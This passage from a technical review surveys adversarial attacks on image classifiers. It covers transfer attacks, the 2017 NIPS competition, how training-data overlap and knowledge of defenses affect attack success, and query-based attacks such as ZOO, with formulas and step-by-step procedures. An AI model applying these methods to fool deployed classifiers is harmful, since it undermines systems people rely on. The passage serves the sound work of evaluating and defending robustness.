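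The attack was about half as successful on Clarifai, even by a more lenient standard. The attackers lacked several pieces of knowledge at once, so the comparison can't show which gap lowered the success rate. Clarifai may also have trained on some of ImageNet's photographs, and nobody outside the company could check. The test does show that an attacker can succeed without knowing whether the training data match, which makes it stricter than the tests between ImageNet networks. But in most of their other experiments, Liu and colleagues used surrogates trained on the target's full training set, even though they had criticized Papernot and colleagues for controlling the target's data.

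### The 2017 competition

The arrangement became a public contest in 2017, when Google Brain organized a competition on adversarial examples for the machine-learning conference NIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Entrants submitted programs in three tracks: non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks, and defenses, meaning classifiers built to resist attack. The organizers ran every attack on a set of images and then every defense on every altered image.

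An attack received one point each time a defense misclassified an image or, in the targeted track, gave the chosen label. A defense received one point for each correct label. For each batch of 100 images, the organizers drew a limit ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, and no pixel could change by more than ε. Even the highest limit keeps the root-mean-square change at 16 or below, so the changes were smaller than those of Liu and colleagues. Attacks had 500 seconds per batch and could not query the defenses. Three optional development rounds scored entries against one another, which gave entrants some feedback, but much less than queries would have.

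The 5,000 images in the final round were new and secret, but the organizers chose them to fit ImageNet's categories so that entrants could reuse existing classifiers. Attackers therefore knew all the possible labels and could expect most defenses to start from networks trained on ImageNet. They didn't know which network a defense used or how the defense altered an image before classifying it.

The team TsAIL won both attack tracks with a method that adds momentum to the fast gradient sign method. It takes several small steps, and before each one it updates a running total of the gradients:

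gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁
xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

∇J is the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ. Dividing it by the sum of its absolute values, ‖∇J‖₁, gives every step's gradient the same weight, and μ sets how much of the running total carries over. In the non-targeted track, TsAIL took ten steps with μ = 1. An attack that follows only the latest gradient can exploit quirks of the surrogate, and the team credits the running total with making its examples transfer better.

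TsAIL's winning non-targeted attack used an ensemble of eight ImageNet networks, four of them hardened by training on adversarial examples. The second-place defense randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to one of these four networks. The "black-box" attacker therefore already had the classifier's parameters and lacked only the resizing and padding step. The network was also available to everyone as the organizers' baseline. All three defenses that Kurakin and colleagues describe in detail relied on ImageNet images or on networks trained on them.

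The winning non-targeted attack fooled the defenses 78% of the time on average, and the winning targeted attack produced the chosen label 40% of the time. The best defense classified 95% of the altered images correctly on average, but only 12% of those made by the attack that worked best against it. These numbers are useful for comparing entries but give little information about classifiers trained on private images, because none of the defenses described uses one.

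The report on the competition allows black-box attackers to train a surrogate on the target's own dataset, or on other data from the same distribution. Other definitions from these years differed. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reserves the term for cases where neither the model nor its training dataset is accessible. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), the attacker lacks only "the model parameters or gradients". Definitions that don't rule out access to the training data are still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a transfer-based black-box attack as one without the target's parameters, gradients or answers to queries, and its threat model does not mention the training data.

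### Similar labels, different images

In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested targeted attacks with the surrogate and the target trained on different data, a setting they call "strict blackbox". They describe the shared dataset as an "often overlooked (but critical) detail" of black-box transfer attacks, and point out that real training data may be secret for commercial, security or privacy reasons.

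The experiment used two subsets of ImageNet, A and B, with no images in common. Each has 15 broad classes, ten of which appear in both. Both have a class called "bird", for example, but in A it contains jays, magpies and three other species, while in B it contains robins, chickadees and three others. The surrogate was always a ResNet-50 and the target a DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture. The attack could change each pixel by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale.

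The table compares two attacks on a target trained on B. The momentum attack is a targeted version of TsAIL's method. The feature attack, by Inkawhich and colleagues, also alters the image so that the surrogate's inner layers respond as they would to an image of the chosen class. Each cell gives the share of images that the target misclassified, followed by the share that it labeled as the chosen class.

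| Surrogate trained on | Target's images included? | Momentum attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, like the target | All | 33.5% / 21.4% | 81.8% / 78.5% |
| A | None | 37.8% / 11.7% | 77.0% / 63.1% |
| All of ImageNet, with 1,000 narrower labels | All | 16.4% / 3.3% | 48.8% / 36.3% |

Shared training images mattered mainly to attackers who wanted a particular wrong answer. Without shared images, the momentum attack produced the chosen label about half as often, and the feature attack did so 15 percentage points less often. With the roles reversed, so that the target was trained on A, the feature attack's drop was 22 points. The effect on errors of any kind was smaller, and the momentum attack caused slightly more of them when the surrogate was trained on different images, whichever way the roles were assigned.

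More surprisingly, the attacker in the bottom row did worse than the one who had none of the target's images but a similar set of labels. This attacker had trained a surrogate on all of the target's images and many others, but with 1,000 narrow categories instead of 15 broad ones. The best variant of the feature attack only narrowed the gap, reaching 45.5% for the chosen label. In this experiment, learning a similar task helped more than having the same images.

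Attacking a network trained on all of ImageNet from a surrogate trained on only part of it was harder still. The feature attack produced the chosen label about 12% of the time when the surrogate was trained on A or B, 24% when it was trained on a larger subset with 20 classes, and 58% in the usual test, where both networks were trained on all of ImageNet. But all of these datasets came from the same collection, so an attacker who photographed or downloaded new images would face further differences in how people had chosen, framed and labeled them.

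A later paper by the same group, *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021), found that targeted attacks can succeed even when the two models also have no labels in common. The attacker first works out which of the surrogate's classes correspond most closely to each of the target's, and then aims at those classes.

### Varying the overlap

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied the overlap in steps, whereas these tests compare a few fixed situations. They argue that an attacker probably knows more about the architecture than about the training set, the reverse of the usual assumption, because companies often publish what kind of model they use but rarely share their labeled data. One of their examples is a hospital that uses a classifier to judge pain from facial expressions.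 A patient who wants to fake pain to get drugs could collect pictures of faces, but can't query the system and probably doesn't know which categories of pain it uses.

They therefore gave the attacker the target's exact architecture and varied everything else. Each model learned half of a dataset's classes from half of its images. The overlap between the two models' classes ranged from a few or none to all, as did the overlap between their images within the shared classes. For the main comparisons, they trained both models from scratch five times for each combination. They measured success by how far the attack lowered the target's accuracy on the shared classes.

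The table shows the correlation between success and each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 would mean that success rises in a straight line with overlap, and a negative correlation means that success tends to fall as overlap increases. Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale images of clothing, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small color photographs, and Mini-ImageNet contains somewhat larger color photographs.

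| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Richards and colleagues conclude that success does not depend on overlap in the expected way, and they have no explanation for the changes of sign. Their conclusion fits the table as a whole, but on both datasets with 100 classes, the attack clearly worked better when the models shared more training images. The odd result for image overlap comes from CIFAR-10, where each model had only five classes to learn.

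On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, attack results varied more between runs when the surrogate and target shared fewer classes, so an attacker with only one try couldn't predict how well it would go. Richards and colleagues reduced this uncertainty with a masked attack. At every step, it computes the change to the image with a random selection of the surrogate's output scores switched off, and averages the result over 100 such selections. This prevents the attack from relying on an easy confusion between two particular labels, such as two breeds of dog, one of which the target may not have been trained on. With masking, success hardly depended on how many classes the models shared, and rose steadily as they shared more images.

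The overlap also affected adversarial training, a common defense. When both models were trained on adversarial examples, the targets often did worse under attack than ordinary ones, by as much as 5.9 percentage points when the models had few classes in common. The defense did best when both models had the same classes and data, which is how researchers usually test it.

These results are hard to compare with those on ImageNet. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, nearly five times the highest limit in the NIPS competition if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. Yet success on Mini-ImageNet was only 35% in one of the better combinations. One reason may be the attack, which took up to 1,000 steps, each along the surrogate's current gradient. TsAIL had warned that attacks of this type fit the surrogate too closely. Richards and colleagues also tried a momentum attack, but with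 so many steps it helped only slightly, if at all. They note that their models can't be compared directly with those in other studies because each was trained on only half the data.

### Two million scraped images

*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier attacks and records whether the surrogate and target in each paper had training data or labels in common. It lists only two as having no overlap in training data: the 2013 work of Szegedy and colleagues and the query-based attack of Papernot and colleagues. Even in those two, the surrogate and target had the same labels. The list omits Liu and colleagues and their test on Clarifai, and because it gives each paper one entry, it doesn't show that Szegedy and colleagues also ran tests with shared data. But it supports the claim that sharing a dataset was normal.

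To measure its effect, Jalwana and colleagues wrote a program that collected about two million pictures from Flickr, Google and similar services by searching for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They used a much smaller part of this collection in their experiments. They picked 25 classes, ten of which are not in ImageNet, removed irrelevant pictures by hand (about a quarter of the total), and trained surrogates on roughly 1,000 pictures per class.

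They trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into patterns, until adding its patterns to pictures fooled the surrogates. The attack therefore doesn't compute a separate change for each image. They then added the patterns to ImageNet pictures and measured how far the accuracy of three ready-made ImageNet networks fell. For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates that others had trained on ImageNet itself. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

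| Surrogates | Scraped pictures, 14 classes | Scraped pictures, 24 or 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Jalwana and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge helps the attacker significantly and that earlier papers overestimated transfer. The ImageNet surrogates did best in every row, so the direction of the effect is clear, but their advantage over the surrogates for 24 or 25 classes was only 4 to 14 points. They were also trained on all 1,000 labels and far more pictures, so the effect of the shared images alone could be smaller than the table suggests. An attacker with about 25,000 pictures from the internet did most of the damage that an attacker with the full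 training set could do.

Two features of the experiment may have favored the scraped pictures. ImageNet's pictures also came from Flickr and search engines, so the two collections probably look much alike. The experiment also covered only six classes, including tanks, gorillas and koalas, which are easy to search for. A private collection of medical scans would be much harder to imitate. Jalwana and colleagues don't state how large the changes to the pictures were, which rules out a comparison with the other attacks in this section.

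In some later work, the attacker's data differs more from the target's. *NAT* (2025) trains a generator on one dataset and attacks classifiers trained on three specialized ones, including datasets of bird species and aircraft types. Without an attack, these classifiers averaged 91% accuracy. With one try per image, older generator attacks lowered this to between 50% and 71%, and *NAT* lowered it to 41%. With 40 tries per image, *NAT* lowered it to 12%. Attacks clearly can transfer between datasets, but the results varied greatly with the attack, so testing only a weak one could overstate how much an attacker needs the target's data.

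### The case for a shared dataset

The convention is realistic for some targets, because many developers build on public datasets or adapt a network that someone else trained on one. An attacker who suspects this can download the same network. For these targets, a test that left out surrogates trained on the same images would underestimate the danger. Even Richards and colleagues, who reject the convention, gave their attacker the target's exact architecture because so many systems reuse the same few designs.

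Computing time is another reason, since testing ready-made networks requires no training, while varying the overlap means training new pairs of models for every combination. Richards and colleagues needed about 300 hours on graphics processors to train their models for CIFAR-100 alone. They estimated that the full study would take around 40,000 hours on ImageNet, so they did only a few single runs there.

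A fixed dataset also makes attacks comparable. If one team trains its surrogate on ImageNet and another on scraped pictures, a difference in their success rates could come from the attacks or from the data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, built a benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks for this reason. They had found that papers often tested new methods on too few networks or combined them with outdated techniques, so the source of an improvement was unclear.

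In their benchmark, Li and colleagues explicitly assume that "nothing except for the training data is known about the victim model", so the attacker does not know its architecture, parameters or preprocessing. They say that almost all recent transfer attacks rely on the same assumption about the data, because the attacker either trains on the target's dataset or finds a model that someone else trained on it. They use ten networks of very different designs as surrogates and as targets, and limit each pixel's change to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

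Even when the models were trained on the same images, the targets' accuracy depended heavily on the choice of attack. A basic attack that took many small steps, crafted on a ResNet-50, left the targets with an average accuracy of about 88%. The best combination of refinements reduced accuracy to 42%, averaged over all ten surrogates. If the training data had also varied, it would have been difficult to tell how much each refinement contributed.

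This justifies using a shared dataset to rank attacks, but not to estimate how often they would succeed against a company that trains on its own pictures. A researcher can do both by running the same attacks with and without shared data, as Inkawhich and colleagues did. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for programs that recognize faked images, separates four cases, according to whether the attacker and the defender have the same dataset, the same architecture, both or neither. In its terms, the usual black-box test between two ImageNet networks is "cross-model", meaning that only the architecture differs.

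## When only the weights were secret

In the usual transfer test between two ImageNet networks, the attacker has the target's training images. Researchers who tested defenses often gave the attacker everything except the trained weights, including the architecture, the training code and the defense itself, and still called the attack black-box.

Many of these tests concerned adversarial training, which hardens a network by showing it adversarial examples with their correct labels while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as

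min_θ E[ max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ, of at most ε per pixel, that maximizes the loss J on image x. In the outer part, the owner looks for the parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average (E) over all images.

Computing the worst change exactly is impractical, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method:

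xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

The attack starts from a random point near the image and takes steps of size α. After each step, Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. For the color photographs of CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. A pixel with an original value of 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the next three steps all raise it, it goes to 105, 107 and then 108, because 109 is out of range.

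Without the defense, their larger CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 95.2% of ordinary test images but only 4.1% of those altered by a seven-step attack that used its parameters. With the defense, it correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary images and 50.0% of attacked ones.

### Two black-box attackers, 22 points apart

Mądry and colleagues attacked their defended networks from several sources, labeled by letter. A is the defended network itself, so an attack from A is white-box. A′ is an independent copy with the same architecture and the same adversarial training, but different random starting weights. A_nat has the same architecture but was trained only on natural, unaltered images. B, which they used only for MNIST, is a convolutional network with a different architecture. They called the attacks from A′, A_nat and B black-box.

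They describe a transfer attacker as knowing "the (rough) model architecture and the training data set". An attacker who builds A′ also needs to know the exact architecture and the defense.

An appendix to the paper makes it possible to separate the two by adding a narrower version of the network and a weaker form of adversarial training that uses one-step examples. The table shows how many images the defended wide network still classified correctly after a seven-step attack from each source.

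| Source of the attack | Same width as the target? | Training | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (A) | Yes | PGD | 50.0% |
| Independent copy (A′) | Yes | PGD | 64.2% |
| Narrow network | No | PGD | 72.1% |
| Ordinary copy (A_nat) | Yes | Natural images only | 86.0% |
| Wide network, weaker defense | Yes | One-step examples | 86.3% |
| Narrow ordinary network | No | Natural images only | 86.4% |

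The attack from A_nat lowered the target's accuracy by 1.3 points, and the attack from A′ lowered it by 23.1. Knowing the defense helped the attacker most. Matching the target's width added 7.9 points to the drop when the surrogate had the same defense, but only 0.4 when it had none. Knowing only that the owner used some kind of adversarial training would not have been enough, because the surrogate trained on one-step examples was no more useful than an undefended one. It probably had no real resistance to attacks with many steps, since a direct seven-step attack reduced its own accuracy to zero.

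The defended copy was a good surrogate because it matched the target, and it worked poorly against other targets. When Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinary wide network, examples from an ordinary copy reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, while examples from a PGD-trained copy left it at 79.7%. The 0.0% is hard to explain, since an attack that used the network's own parameters left it at 4.1%, but a gap of almost 80 points leaves little doubt that the ordinary copy was the better surrogate for this network.

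The choice of attack also mattered to an attacker who had copied everything but the weights. A 30-step attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss function was almost as damaging as the best PGD attack when aimed directly at the target, leaving it with 46.8% accuracy. When the same attack was computed on A′ and transferred to the target, accuracy was 78.7%.

In their introduction, Mądry and colleagues report the CIFAR-10 network's black-box accuracy as more than 64%, the figure for A′. They explain in a footnote that networks with the same architecture and training method are probably the worst case for transfer. Reporting the lower figure was prudent, but a reader who knows only that the attack was black-box can't tell whether to expect 64% or 86%.

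### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, the source of the attack made much less difference. The defended network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the attack | Accuracy after a 40-step PGD attack | Accuracy after the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself (A) | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| Independent copy (A′) | 96.0% | 95.7% |
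| Different architecture (B) | 96.4% | 95.4% |

The strongest attack from B was slightly more successful than the strongest from A′, so these results give no sign that an exact copy of the architecture helped.

This may have more to do with the digits than with the attackers. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the defended network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which set every pixel below some threshold to zero. These filters erase small changes to a black background, whichever surrogate they came from. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, note that turning every pixel fully black or fully white protects a digit classifier about as well as adversarial training does. No such simple trick works for color photographs, so CIFAR-10 is the more informative of the two tests.

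### The public challenges

In the summer of 2017 the same group invited anyone to attack its networks. The rules in *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) are almost identical. The organizers released the training code and the architecture but withheld the weights to "ensure that the attacks are indeed black-box". They also withheld the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images, because anyone with the code and the seed could try to recreate the network. Entrants could download two other networks with the same architecture, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Both datasets were already public.

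| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First entries | June 28, 2017 | July 12, 2017 |
| Release of the secret weights | October 19, 2017 | December 10, 2017 |
| Lowest accuracy in the black-box phase | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| Organizers' best white-box attack after the release | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Lowest later white-box result listed | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |

The weights therefore stayed secret for nearly four months in one case and about five in the other, instead of the planned two or so. The organizers had published a digital fingerprint of each secret file at the start, so entrants could check afterwards that the released network was the one they had attacked.

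Entrants could also query the model indirectly. They emailed altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and the organizers replied with the network's prediction for each. One entry therefore gave an attacker more labels than the roughly 6,400 that Papernot and colleagues had needed to build their surrogate of MetaMind's classifier. Entrants needed the labels less, because they could already train a near-copy of the target from the published code.

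The CIFAR-10 results agree with the paper. A one-step attack generated from the adversarially trained public network left the secret network with 67.25% accuracy, compared with 85.23% for the same attack generated from the ordinary public network. All the listed black-box attacks are the organizers' initial entries.

On MNIST the order was reversed. The same PGD attack left accuracy at 97.79% when it was generated on the adversarially trained public network and at 96.81% when it was generated on the ordinary one. Florian Tramèr trained three new copies with the published defense and attacked them together, which lowered accuracy to 93.54%. Only one black-box entry beat this, using a network trained to generate adversarial examples. Knowing the defense seems to have helped on MNIST too, but a single defended surrogate was not enough to exploit it.

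### A defense against transferred examples

Tramèr was also first author of the paper that defined this kind of attacker most precisely. Tramèr and colleagues describe training as

θ ← train(f, X, Y, r)

The procedure "train" takes an architecture f, images X with labels Y, and random numbers r, and produces the parameters θ. A white-box attacker knows the procedure, all its inputs, and θ. A black-box attacker knows the architecture and the procedure, including any defense in it, and can collect images from the same source as X, but doesn't know r or θ. Tramèr and colleagues add that the attackers in their own experiments were slightly stronger, because they trained on X and Y themselves. Those attackers lacked only the random numbers and the resulting weights.

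Their main finding was that an attacker without a network's parameters could do more damage than one who had them and used the same method. They tested an Inception v3 network for ImageNet that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had hardened by training it on one-step adversarial examples. It misclassified 22.0% of ordinary images and 26.8% of one-step examples computed from its own parameters, so by that test the hardening seemed to have worked. Its error rate rose to 36.5% on one-step examples computed from an undefended Inception v4.

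Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. The network had learned a loss that curved sharply around each image, so a single step along its own gradient produced a harmless change even though the network had not become much more robust. Another network's gradient did not have this flaw.

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the adversarial examples used in training on other networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained cannot make those examples easier by distorting its own gradient. The error on examples from Inception v4 fell from 36.5% to 29.6% in the better of two versions. But the error on one-step examples computed from the network's own parameters rose from 26.8% to 43.1%, and the error on ordinary images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. Tramèr and colleagues considered this worthwhile because they thought attackers without the parameters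 were more realistic. A larger network they trained this way won the first round of the 2017 NIPS defense competition, and most of the top defenses in the final round built on it.

How well a defense against black-box attackers works depends heavily on which attackers it faces. Tramèr and colleagues define their attacker as knowing that the owner used ensemble adversarial training, but their test examples came from an undefended Inception v4, so the attacker made no use of that knowledge. When they earlier attacked the network of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, a hardened surrogate was about as effective as the undefended ones. That result may have made the omission look harmless, but all of these attacks were one-step.

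### When copying the defense pays off

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) tested both kinds of attack in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*. They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, some normally and some with one-step adversarial examples, and gave surrogates and targets different starting weights. The table shows the target's accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 16.

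| Target | One step, ordinary surrogate | One step, hardened surrogate | Many steps, ordinary surrogate | Many steps, hardened surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.2% | 31.6% | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| Hardened | 66.7% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.5% |

One-step attacks worked better with the ordinary surrogate against both targets, which fits the results of Tramèr and colleagues, while many-step attacks worked best when the surrogate matched the target. Na and colleagues suggest that a hardened network's gradient at the original image points toward a weak adversarial example, so a one-step attack that follows it is also weak. A many-step attack recomputes the gradient at each step, and the changes it produced on two separately hardened networks were similar.

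"Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding" found that many-step adversarial examples transfer easily between networks trained with the same strategy. It concluded that a defender should always test against surrogates trained with the same strategy as the target. Its defense, cascade adversarial training, builds on the finding by adding many-step examples from an already hardened network to the training data.

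The rule held less well in their 110-layer networks. A target hardened with one-step examples kept 73.2% accuracy against attacks from a surrogate hardened the same way and 70.5% against those from an ordinary one, but only 27.9% when the surrogate was trained with ensemble adversarial training. Ensemble-trained surrogates, with or without an extra term in the loss, did the most damage to five of the six targets. Na and colleagues think that deeper networks have more freedom to end up in different states, so two copies of the same defense have less in common. An attacker who knows the defense may do better with a surrogate that uses a different one than with a copy.

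Later defenses are much stronger, and Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested in *RobustBlack* whether attackers can use them as surrogates. They ran a range of published attacks on ImageNet networks, changing each pixel by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. Most of the attacks used a single surrogate, and for these they compared an ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture.

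The robust surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.42 percentage points against four defended targets, but lowered them by 35.19 points against an undefended ResNet-50. The GHOST attack's success rate, for example, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% against Swin-L, a strongly defended network, but fell from 49.36% to 17.95% against the ResNet-50. So an attacker who guesses wrong about whether the target is defended succeeds less often, especially if they assumed a defense that isn't there.

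The highest success rate Djilani and colleagues highlight against Swin-L is 12.55%, up from 1.26%, for BASES, an attack that queries the target to decide how much weight to give each surrogate. This comparison is less clean than the one for GHOST, because the robust version of BASES included Swin-B, a smaller model from the target's family with the same defense. In general, though, the surrogates did not have to be closely related to the target. The gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. For these newer defenses, knowing that the target is robust may already give the attacker part of the advantage of having a copy, although most attempts on Swin-L still failed.

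### Kerckhoffs's principle and the label

Kerckhoffs's principle, that only the key should need to be secret, gave defenders a good reason to tell the attacker so much, since it applies to defenses as well as ciphers. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), it is unreasonable to assume that a defense algorithm will stay secret, "even in black-box threat models". An owner may keep some limited information secret, but must justify this and make sure queries can't reveal it.

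*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports breaking seven defenses, sets a minimum standard under which the attacker should know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. Even the attack from A′ was too weak a test by this standard because it made no queries.

The principle also makes practical sense, because researchers publish their defenses and a company's engineers can take what they know to another job. An owner can replace leaked weights by training again from a different seed, but would have to invent a new defense if the old one worked only while it was secret.

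But secret weights protect a model less well than a secret key protects an encrypted message. Decrypting a message with the wrong AES key produces gibberish. The attacker who trained A′ had, in effect, the right algorithm and the wrong key, and still did 62% of the damage of a direct seven-step attack (23.1 points out of 37.3). Some later defenses therefore add an actual secret key, which scrambles or transforms the input before classification. Papers differ on what to call an attacker who lacks only this key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) uses "gray-box", while *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) allows for such a secret even in a white-box setting.

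Kerckhoffs's principle justifies giving the attacker extensive knowledge when testing a defense. If the defense survives an attacker who can train a copy of it, the owner has less to fear from one who can't. But the results on MNIST and those of one-step attacks on ImageNet show that the surrogate built with the most knowledge of the target does not always produce the strongest attack, so a careful defender would try several surrogates and report the lowest accuracy.

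When a paper presents an attack, though, the same assumption makes the attack look more successful than it would be for an outsider, who may not know that the target has a defense, let alone which one. The 64.2% from A′ is a cautious estimate of how well the CIFAR-10 defense holds up, but it is probably too pessimistic as a forecast of what an outsider could do to the network.

In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2018) accept the assumption but don't call it "black-box". They call an attacker who knows everything about the training process except the resulting parameters "translucent-box", because the box "is not really 'black'", and keep "black-box" for attackers who can only query the target. They also object to using the term for attacks that ignore the defense, because such tests depart from Kerckhoffs's principle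 and provide little information about security. The attack from A_nat ignores the defense, yet the table of Mądry and colleagues gives it the same label as the attack from A′.

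## Attacks by query, and the preprocessing they left out

Several attacks from 2016 to 2018 come close to being query-only, the kind Ge and colleagues reserved the word "black-box" for. They need no surrogate, training images or knowledge of the architecture, because they use the target's answers to work out how to change an image. However, they send thousands or even millions of queries per image, and many of them need confidence scores as well as labels. In most of the experiments, the researchers also sent arrays of numbers directly to the network, already in the right size and range, whereas a real service resizes, crops or compresses a picture first.

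### Changing a few pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, began by picking a pixel at random, changing it drastically and checking whether the label changed. With the largest change they tried on CIFAR-10, almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels were each enough to fool the network. But the altered values were far outside the range of real pixels, so no image file could contain them.

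Their second attack keeps every pixel within range and chooses the pixels by local search:

1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random.
2. Change each of them in turn, query the target, and record the probability it gives to the correct label.
3. Find the five pixels that lowered this probability most, and apply a smaller change to all five.
4. Query the new image. If the label is still correct, go back to step 2 with the pixels surrounding those five, for up to 150 rounds.

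On CIFAR-10 this raised one network's error rate from 11.65% to 97.63% while changing under 4% of the pixels. On ImageNet it raised the error rate of a small VGG network from 58.27% to 93.59%, and that of a 19-layer one from 46.40% to 72.07%. Both ImageNet networks already made many mistakes without the attack. Of the pictures each had classified correctly, the attack made the small network misclassify about 85% and the 19-layer one about 48%.

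Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan say that "a small number of queries" is enough, but they report the attack's running time, not the number of queries it used. Their settings allow up to 500 queries in each round after the first, or nearly 80,000 in total for an ImageNet picture. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, later put the average on CIFAR-10 at 17,000 queries, for a version of the attack that succeeded 70% of the time.

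Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's attacker has no access to the network's architecture, parameters or training data. But their experiments assume that every image has already been normalized, meaning that its pixel values have been rescaled for classification. The ImageNet networks normalized images in different ways, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan reproduced each procedure from its published description. Their attack needs the normalized values because it pushes a pixel in a direction that depends on whether its value is positive or negative. An attacker who didn't know which pixel values the owner's procedure turns into zero could not run the attack as written.

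### ZOO and the price of a gradient

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the target's gradient itself. The name stands for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimizing a function by using only its values and not its derivatives. For each pixel, the attack queries the target twice, once with the pixel slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered:

ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

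Here f is a loss that the attacker computes from the scores the target returns, eᵢ is a vector with a 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. The result ĝᵢ approximates the i-th entry of the gradient. With an estimate for every entry, the attacker can run a white-box attack, in this case Carlini and Wagner's.

A color image for the Inception v3 network has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. At two queries per value, a full gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore estimates only 128 entries of the gradient at a time and updates the corresponding values right away. For large images, it also searches for a 32 × 32 pattern of changes, enlarges it to cover the image, and later concentrates on the regions where the changes have been largest.

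On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO always produced a wrong label. When the attacker chose which wrong label to produce, it succeeded 98.9% of the time on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues also ran the surrogate attack of Papernot and colleagues, using a surrogate with the target's exact architecture. It produced a wrong label at most 40.6% of the time on MNIST and 76.1% on CIFAR-10. These success rates don't account for the number of queries. The surrogate attack needed a few thousand labels for all the images together. ZOO's settings for MNIST allow nearly seven million queries for a single digit, though the search can stop early.

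On ImageNet, ZOO fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 pictures. It used up to 384,000 queries per picture, two for each of the 192,000 gradient entries it estimated. Chen and colleagues tried one targeted attack, which made the model label a bagel as a "grand piano". It first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

They write that their setting fits public image-recognition services, but they attacked only networks on their own machines. Their value of h suggests that the attack would not have worked unchanged on a service that takes ordinary image files. These files store each color value as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 neighboring levels are about 0.004 apart, nearly 40 times h. The two altered pictures would usually round to the same file, so the service would return the same scores for both and the estimated gradient would be zero. A larger h would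 avoid this but give a cruder estimate.

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that several researchers then looked for ways to estimate gradients with fewer queries, including Bhagoji and colleagues (also in 2017) and Ilyas and colleagues.

### Fewer queries, fewer scores, no scores

Ilyas and colleagues saved queries by changing all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies, adds a random pattern to the image and queries the target, then subtracts the same pattern and queries again. If adding the pattern raises the probability of the label the attacker wants, the image should move toward the pattern, and otherwise away from it. The estimate averages over n such patterns:

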